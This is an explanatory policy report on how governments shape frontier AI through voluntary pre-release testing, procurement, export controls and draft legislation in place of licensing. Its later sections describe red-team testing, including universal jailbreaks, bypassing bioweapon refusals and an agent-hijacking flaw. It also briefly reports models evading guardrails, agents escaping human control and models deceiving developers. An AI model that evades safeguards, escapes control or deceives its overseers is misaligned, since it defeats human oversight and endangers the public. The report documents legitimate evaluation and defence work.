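# How governments influence frontier AI through early testing, procurement and privacy rules instead of licensing

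## What counts as an approval system, and who does what

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. American law does not require a developer to get permission before building or releasing one, but in 2026 the US government influenced how developers tested their frontier models, when they released them and which customers got them first. It did this through early testing, conditions on government contracts, privacy enforcement, and penalties under statutes that Congress passed for other purposes. Britain relies mainly on a testing institute with no power to stop a release, and the European Union relies mainly on a statute backed by fines.

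The meaning of "frontier" changes over time, so a rule that uses the word needs a fixed test. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used computing power. Its reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations until the Commerce Department settled on a better test. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 (the June 2026 order) uses hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark. A developer can calculate computing power before training starts, but hacking ability can be measured only once there is a model to test, which is one reason officials want early access. Testing a model by itself can also miss risks. The trade news site PPC Land (2026) reported an analysis in which Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that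 a model that looks unremarkable in isolation could become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and live systems.

### Licensing and its alternatives

Formal licensing, or an approval system, is a legal rule that forbids anyone to build or release a model until a public authority approves it. Drug regulation is a familiar example. An American company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration before it tests a new drug on people, and it may start 30 days later unless the agency objects. After the trials, the company submits evidence that the drug is safe and effective, and it may not sell the drug until the agency explicitly approves it. The company bears the burden of proof throughout.

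The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written while the Biden order was in force, describes a full AI licensing regime, with licences for specialised hardware, for creating frontier models and for distributing them. It treats tracking separately, since a government that tracks a company knows what the company is doing but does not decide whether it may continue. The memorandum concludes that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation, but most of the document surveys existing powers that a president could use for parts of one. Those it lists as most promising include the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer-protection law.

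Licensing differs from milder approaches in that a developer breaks the law simply by releasing a model without the government's agreement.

Registration only requires the developer to tell an authority that the model exists. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations, but it doesn't need permission to release the model. Disclosure also requires the developer to hand over or publish information, such as safety test results. A developer that reports alarming results can still release the model without breaking the disclosure rule.

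In a voluntary review, the developer lets a government body test the model before public release and faces no legal penalty for refusing. The June 2026 order sets up this kind of review. Section 3(c) of its official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading it as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) accepts that the order is "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates institutions, including a government-managed review window before release.

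Conditions of purchase bind only companies that want to sell to the government. The only formal consequence of refusing them is losing the sale.

Export controls are harder to classify because they involve a licence. The licence covers exporting a controlled item, which under US rules can include showing it to a foreign national inside the country, but it does not cover release itself. For a developer with customers and staff in many countries, the difference may be small.

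The accord that Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026 is looser than any of these. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls on their frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. The government does no testing under the accord, which creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also likened it to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

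These labels describe legal duties, but developers may have less freedom in practice. If no law requires approval but developers wait for it anyway, the arrangement is de facto licensing. In a memorandum, the Institute for Law & AI identified the Defense Production Act as one route to something similar. The Act lets a president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. Companies could use such an agreement to adopt common safety standards or to limit how quickly they train larger models. The Institute called the possible result a "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime".

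### The 2023 Biden order and its repeal

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required disclosure but not licensing. Most of it gave instructions to federal agencies, and AGORA's catalogue entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classes it as applying primarily to government. But Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a powerful general-purpose model that could threaten security.

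The reports were ongoing and had to cover the model's training and the security around it. They also had to state who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and the model needs to run), how the holders protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its dangerous abilities. Commerce gained no power to stop a release, whatever the reports contained.

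The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that Congress renews every few years. Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Commerce had mostly used it for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and its last survey of the AI sector was in 1994. An open-ended duty to report was new. Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists questioned whether it was lawful, arguing, among other things, that the Act concerns production and not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI thought the public arguments against the order were legally weak, but conceded that using section 705 so aggressively in peacetime was unusual and raised a real worry about executive overreach. Nobody had sued by the time the memorandum appeared, and the repeal left the order's legality unresolved.

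Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and his administration called its requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". Three days later he told officials to end the Biden administration's measures under it. For more than a year, the Trump administration presented deregulation as the way to win a race with China. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the administration's later change of course to several developments: evidence that advanced models were circumventing their guardrails, a dispute between the Pentagon and the developer Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first restricted access to it.

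Biden's order, which Trump later abolished, required companies to report on their own tests. Under the June 2026 order, the government instead asks companies to hand over the model so that it can run its own tests. This is a bigger request, but companies can refuse it, so PPC Land is only partly right to describe the new order as a full circle, a voluntary version of nearly the same thing.

### How a request gets its force

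Without licensing, a government influences a developer through something the developer wants or fears, such as a contract or a penalty. Officials attach a request to it, openly or by implication, and the developer then changes its testing, release date or customer list.

Cooperation has come most easily in testing. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that a Commerce Department centre would lead the evaluations. In an analysis of the June 2026 order, also reported by PPC Land, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expected American developers to take part in its review, if only to avoid more invasive regulation later. Other observers say a government endorsement is valuable when a company is courting large customers.

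Release dates have also changed. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the White House told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The administration had already placed export controls on Fable, the public version of Mythos, so OpenAI had a recent example of what officials could do to a competitor. OpenAI very likely took that into account, though this does not prove that it acted out of fear of the same treatment.

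The European Commission's attempt to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model shows how the US government can influence who a company's customers are. PPC Land, citing CNBC's report based on people familiar with the talks, wrote that Anthropic told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share the model. The Commission had to seek that permission in Washington and confirmed an agreement on June 1, 2026.

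Government pressure can also fail. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that can bar a supplier from government work. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge blocked the designation on the grounds that it was retaliation against protected speech. Developers that want nothing from Washington are even harder to influence. Craig McDonogh, founder of the advisory firm Ethicore Advisors, said that Chinese developers will not submit models for US review under any circumstances, and that American companies with weaker testing can decline without consequence.

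### The public bodies

Several agencies hold one part or another of this influence, and most of them existed long before frontier models did.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
- The National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, runs the classified side of testing and designates covered frontier models.
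- The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, coordinates federal cybersecurity policy and handled the talks with developers over the review framework in August 2026.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies may not export, or may not export to certain countries, without a licence.
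- The Office of Management and Budget, which answers to the president, oversees agency spending and tells agencies what terms to seek when they buy technology.
- The General Services Administration negotiates many of the contracts through which civilian agencies buy software.
- The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer-protection law, including much of American privacy law, and can seek the deletion of models that a company trained on unlawfully obtained data.
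- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's government body for testing frontier models, works by agreement with developers and has carried out joint work with CAISI.
- The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can fine developers that break them.

CAISI has the most direct contact with developers and the least settled position. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced its conversion in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Its name changed again after an order of September 29, 2026, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre's official page, published by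 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that houses it, is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Besides testing, the page lists an odd duty for a technical evaluator, which is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

It is also unclear who runs the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to co-manage the centre: the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report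 that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. If these accounts are correct, the people who test the models work very close to those who bargain with the companies.

### Timeline

- October 30, 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110.
- August 29, 2024: The US AI Safety Institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revoked the Biden order.
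- April 2026: Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners for defensive security work.
- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to government testing before release.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signed the June 2026 order, which set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking ability.
- June 2026: The administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable.
- August 3, 2026: The White House announced that it had finished the framework for the review but did not release the document, as Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported.
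- September 29, 2026: Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- November 3, 2026: The United States held its midterm elections.

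## The political costs of formal licensing

In 2023, OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The same year, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described what a licensing system might look like. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper did not commit their employers to any of its claims.

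The paper's argument rested on three features of the technology. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone expecting or noticing them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models also spread quickly, which lets users get around the developer's safeguards. The paper therefore proposed a process for setting safety standards, a duty to register and report so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some means of making companies comply. One option for compliance was to license the deployment of frontier models and potentially their development too. A milder option was a supervisory authority that finds and punishes violations.

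Anderljung and colleagues conceded that overregulation could stifle innovation and that a regime could move too slowly to keep up with AI. They also admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulation, and that nobody knew where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous" abilities. A licensing authority needs a clear line because it will eventually have to refuse an applicant and defend the refusal. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted the rules to cover models that *could* be dangerous, because many of the checks have to happen before anyone knows whether a model is. This is a sensible precaution, but many harmless models would have to wait for approval along with the dangerous ones.

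### The objections and the replies

American politicians most often object to delay. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, favour early government review, but they grant that a 90-day wait is a real disadvantage, because a company that accepts it ships later than one that doesn't. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed to six model releases in a recent three-month period. Reviewers could easily fall behind at that pace, and Chinese developers would not have to wait for them.

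The usual answer to delay is a legal deadline, after which the developer could go ahead if the authority had not objected, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to object to a drug trial. The authority would still need enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposed testing requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. It also notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing could be faster than building up an industry of private assessors. A deadline works well for routine models but helps much less when a model alarms the testers, because the main purpose of a licence is to let the authority stop such a release for as long as necessary.

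Licensing may also favour large companies, because the cost of preparing an application takes up a larger share of a start-up's revenue than of Google's. This gave smaller developers a reason to distrust OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023. Lawmakers usually respond with a size threshold. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from the summer of 2026, put its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That threshold spares start-ups, but it also exempts a small company that trains a dangerous model.

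The large companies have not all acted as if review would benefit them. Semafor reported that when the White House was preparing its order on frontier models in May 2026, OpenAI supported it, while Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. Both men run companies that could easily pay for compliance. The order was voluntary, so this is only weak evidence of how the companies would respond to a licensing requirement.

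A president who wants formal licensing almost certainly needs Congress to create the power, and Congress is slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. Legislation also raises the question of whether a federal AI law should preempt, or override, state ones. Republicans are divided on this, and Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but worse than no bill because of its sweeping preemption.

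A president who acts alone avoids that fight but has doubtful legal authority. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) asked which legal powers the administration meant to use to restrict models, and whether it would use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States. Frazier and Rozenshtein think that only Congress can produce stable AI policy under this president.

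Licensing could also face a free-speech challenge. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get permission before they publish. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before a final decision. A developer could similarly argue that putting a model's weights online is publication.

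One weakness in the comparison is that people read and discuss source code, while weights are long lists of numbers useful only to a computer. A government could also argue that it is regulating what a model can do, such as breaking into a bank, and not any idea the model expresses. Even if the courts treated weights as speech, a licence might survive. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. An AI licence that followed those rules would be quite unlike drug approval, where the company has to prove that its product is safe.

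Some critics worry less about the rules than about who would apply them. Every developer would need a licence, so a president could use licensing to reward friends and punish enemies. Frazier and Rozenshtein see a smaller version of this danger even in voluntary review, where officials who help choose "trusted partners", the organisations that get a model early, can favour some over others. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the worry plausible.

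The industry could also capture the regulator. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* described a draft order, circulated by the administration, for a self-regulatory organisation of leading AI companies. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged senators to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards.

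Supporters of legislation reply that the informal alternative is easier to abuse. A statute can require published criteria and written reasons, and give companies the right to appeal. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has called access through back channels "opaque and essentially lawless". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody knows why certain models were too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes government vetting, but its complaint is also a good argument for writing the rules down. Anthropic could sue over the Pentagon's designation because it was a formal act, whereas a developer that delays a release after a phone call has much less evidence to present in court.

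Finally, licensing exposes the regulator to blame. If an approved model later helps criminals shut down a hospital, people will ask who approved it. Few people notice when an agency holds back a useful model for six months, so its officials have good reason to be too cautious. Critics have said this about drug regulation for decades.

One remedy is to keep the developer legally responsible whatever the agency decides. The Institute for Security and Technology says that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, would give a regime's other duties real consequences, though it concedes that a workable standard is hard to design. Refusing to license doesn't fully protect the government from blame either, once officials have early access to models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, asked what the government planned to do with a model it received 30 days early. After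 a serious attack, the public would ask the same about a model that officials had tested but had no power to stop.

### May 2026: from drug approval to a 30-day review

The Trump administration came closer to licensing than its final order suggests. In early May, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before they reached the market. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, citing the New York Times, described a planned working group of officials and technology executives that would design the process. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them. Sources at the leading companies told Axios that the companies were cooperating, partly to avoid something more drastic.

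On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that models would be released after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). He was describing formal licensing, and his comparison shaped the rest of the debate. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* says that the idea met resistance from the technology industry and other parts of the White House.

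The draft order that leaked later that month was far milder. Most of it dealt with the government's own defences. It directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to strengthen civilian networks, expanded the hiring of security staff, and created a clearinghouse under the Treasury for finding and fixing software flaws. It also proposed a voluntary framework for developers, under which a company could ask whether its model was powerful enough to qualify and then give the government access for up to 90 days before release. The draft already contained the clause disclaiming mandatory licensing. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump abandons FDA for AI proposal*, its one mandatory provision directed the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers.

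On May 20, the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on planes to Washington.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had called Trump that morning. Sacks had left his post as the president's AI and crypto adviser in late March, as Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) notes, and one official said he made the call "unbeknownst to anybody". He reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review could become de facto licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor's sources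 said the opponents found allies on the vice president's staff and at the National Economic Council, which Hassett runs.

Speaking to reporters, Trump put the delay down to parts of the order that he disliked, and said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. One of Axios's sources said Trump "just hates regulation".

People in the industry also had narrower complaints. One source did not understand why the Treasury would lead on software vulnerabilities when other agencies normally do that work. The source also wondered whether a company that gave its model to the US government for 90 days could still share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

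The administration also faced pressure to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a White House faction that wanted the order signed. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory. People whose support Trump valued therefore criticized the order both as too strong and as too weak.

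Trump signed a revised version on June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The main reported change cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) quotes Sacks calling this a "game changer", because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

The shorter window resolved the objection about delay, at least for Sacks. It also eased the problem with allied governments, since any hold on sharing a model would be shorter. But it worsened the shortage of testers, because the government now had a third of the time to examine each model. The signed order still included the Treasury in the clearinghouse and let the National Security Agency decide which models qualified, which left officials with the discretion that worried Frazier and Rozenshtein.

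The fear of de facto licensing was harder to answer. The disclaimer in the signed order was already in the draft that Sacks opposed, so it could not have been a concession to him. It also governs only what the order authorises, and can't stop a developer from deciding that it would be unwise to release a model before officials are happy. Writing for Just Security, a supporter of mandatory review pointed out that the same section of the order creates a government benchmark for dangerous hacking ability, which a compulsory system would need. Sacks therefore had reason to worry about where voluntary review might lead, and critics soon charged that licensing had arrived anyway.

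PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry had counted on Trump to leave them alone, but before the end of June his administration's vetting plans had them wishing for Biden-style regulation.

### Congress and the midterms

Over the summer, the debate in Congress moved from whether to regulate frontier AI towards how, partly because of a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped human control. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote that month in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the biggest AI companies were themselves "clamoring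 for regulation".

By October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had endorsed a "kill switch" for models that go rogue, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The article also reports a fear among Democrats that Republicans would rush through their own bill after the election, before the new Congress met. Democrats were also proposing plans, including a framework of six principles from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) presents the framework as a guide for both Congress and the executive.

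Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 3 midterms and will take control in January 2027. The majority party chairs the committees and largely decides which bills come to a vote, so the plans Democrats proposed before the election now have a better chance of reaching the floor.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier AI that Congress had in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the summer drafts, none would override stronger state laws.

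All three also face the same obstacles. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January lapse, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. After that, a bill needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Democrats do not have that many seats, so they will need Republican votes, Trump's agreement or both.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The first version, from July, required developers to publish safety frameworks, issue transparency reports when they released new models, and report serious incidents, including theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and license "independent verification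 organizations", the private bodies that check developers. The models themselves would not need a licence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that in an emergency the commerce secretary could order a company to suspend or restrict a model, even one that it used only internally.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill. It still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the easiest of the three for developers to accept. But its leading Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, who introduced the July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is not formally backing the new version. Trahan says that they are still talking.

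The revised bill may be harder to pass partly because it preempts fewer state laws. The July bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, so members who wanted a single national rule have less reason to vote for it.

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, would create formal licensing by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the model, and the government would decide whether to approve it. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, developers would gain a written procedure but would be legally required to wait for approval.

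The bill has no Republican sponsor, and every objection to licensing applies to it in full. A developer could challenge the approval requirement as a prior restraint on speech, and the regulator would be responsible for each approval. Republicans who accept informal pressure from a president of their own party may still oppose a permanent approval power that the next president would inherit.

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, although it doesn't use a classic licence. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them to the public or to their own staff. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This veto resembles the FDA's power to object to a drug trial more than its power to approve a drug for sale. Developers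 would still be liable for harm from their models' unintended actions against third parties, which partly answers the worry about blame.

SAFE would also give the government more control than the other two bills over how companies develop their models. CAISI could require a company to limit how quickly its models' capabilities grow or the resources used to build them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. MONITOR's approval comes at release, when a company may already have been using the model internally for months.

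The sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and room for states to adopt stronger rules. Maloy's support makes it the only bipartisan proposal of the three, but one Republican is far short of what a veto-proof majority would require. The text is still a discussion draft, and Beyer says the sponsors want more comments from experts.

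The bill would also need a large staff of government evaluators who understand frontier models well enough to work alongside their developers. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. In the 18 months before December 2026, the White House went from dismissing worries about AI safety to asking OpenAI to stagger a release.

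## Voluntary testing agreements with government institutes

Some developers already consent to a smaller version of the testing that the SAFE AI Act would require. CAISI has had agreements to test American frontier models since 2024, and UK AISI has separate agreements with several of the same developers.

### What the agreements provide for

CAISI's first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda of understanding would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute would also work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. The memoranda are not legally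 binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company can stop sharing models without breaking a contract.

The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions to CAISI and the president's AI Action Plan. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The 2024 announcement was mostly about safety, but the 2026 one, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is about national security and international competition and doesn't contain the word "safety". The work seems to have changed less. According to two sources in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI has continued testing models much as it did under Biden.

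Testing begins when the developer gives CAISI access to a model, often before its public release. Developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. These safeguards include the model's training to refuse dangerous requests and separate filters on its inputs and outputs. A model that refuses to help design a toxin may still know how to do it, and a determined user might get past the refusal. Evaluators also need the model with its safeguards on to test how hard they are to bypass.

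The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and participation by staff from other agencies, who give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from across the government. People well outside the Commerce Department can therefore learn about an unreleased model. However, the director of the National Security Agency has the power to designate a covered frontier model and also sets the standard for designation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this overlap.

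The developer gets the findings too, and can fix any flaws or release the model without fixing them. NIST describes any resulting changes to products as voluntary. The developer can also mention the tests in its system card, the technical report that developers publish with a new model.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The figure appears to include tests both before and after release. CAISI did not say how often developers changed anything as a result. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explaining why.

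### How evaluators measure danger

CAISI and UK AISI have explained some of their methods in detail when writing about Chinese models. In July 2026 they tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

The first test used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and evaluators record how far it gets, up to the point where an attacker could run any code on the target machine. Kimi K3 did not reach that point on any task, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

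The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. CAISI and UK AISI concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended network by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. They claimed no more than this because the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

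The evaluators ran the American models with safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower the scores. Only the developers can arrange this, because the models run on servers they control. Without their cooperation, evaluators could easily mistake a capable model that refuses to help for a weak one.

Biological and chemical risks are harder to test directly. Evaluators can ask a model dangerous questions and check the answers, or measure "uplift", how much more a person can do with the model's help than without it. CAISI has published draft guidance on measuring uplift and is taking comments until February 22, 2027, according to NIST. Evaluators can also try to get past the model's safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes four experts at UK AISI who tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make a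 biological weapon and, when it refused, tried again with their own algorithm.

### What joint testing found in 2025

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what the two institutes had found in their systems.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI understand the system's design, and it later found two new security flaws in the released version. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computers available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but it then developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. It told OpenAI immediately,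 and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI found these flaws in a product that people were already using, even though it had seen the system before release. A single test before release might well have missed them.

UK AISI tested the safeguards that are supposed to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological attacks. The testing started in May 2025 and continued through the release of both products in July and August. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI looked for weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI tested them again.

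The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its policies, and a few to further train its classifiers, the models that flag dangerous content. UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Its testers could still find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. But doing so took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and closed the account.

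Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the classifiers, models with different levels of protection, and documents on how the safeguards worked. Testers could also see the classifiers' scores during testing. After one universal jailbreak got past its standard detection methods, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that technique. This is probably the largest change that either company attributed to the testing.

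Both companies had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, but the institutes did not dispute their accounts. NIST (2025) referred readers to both posts and credited the improvements to CAISI's research and evaluations, and UK AISI also welcomed them. Neither company mentioned a finding that had delayed a release.

### Influence without a veto

Developers have their own reasons to fix most security flaws. OpenAI already wanted to keep strangers out of its customers' sessions, so CAISI only had to find a problem that the company had missed. Testing has less influence when a company and the government disagree about whether something is a problem. As Transformer notes, nobody at a frontier developer or in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

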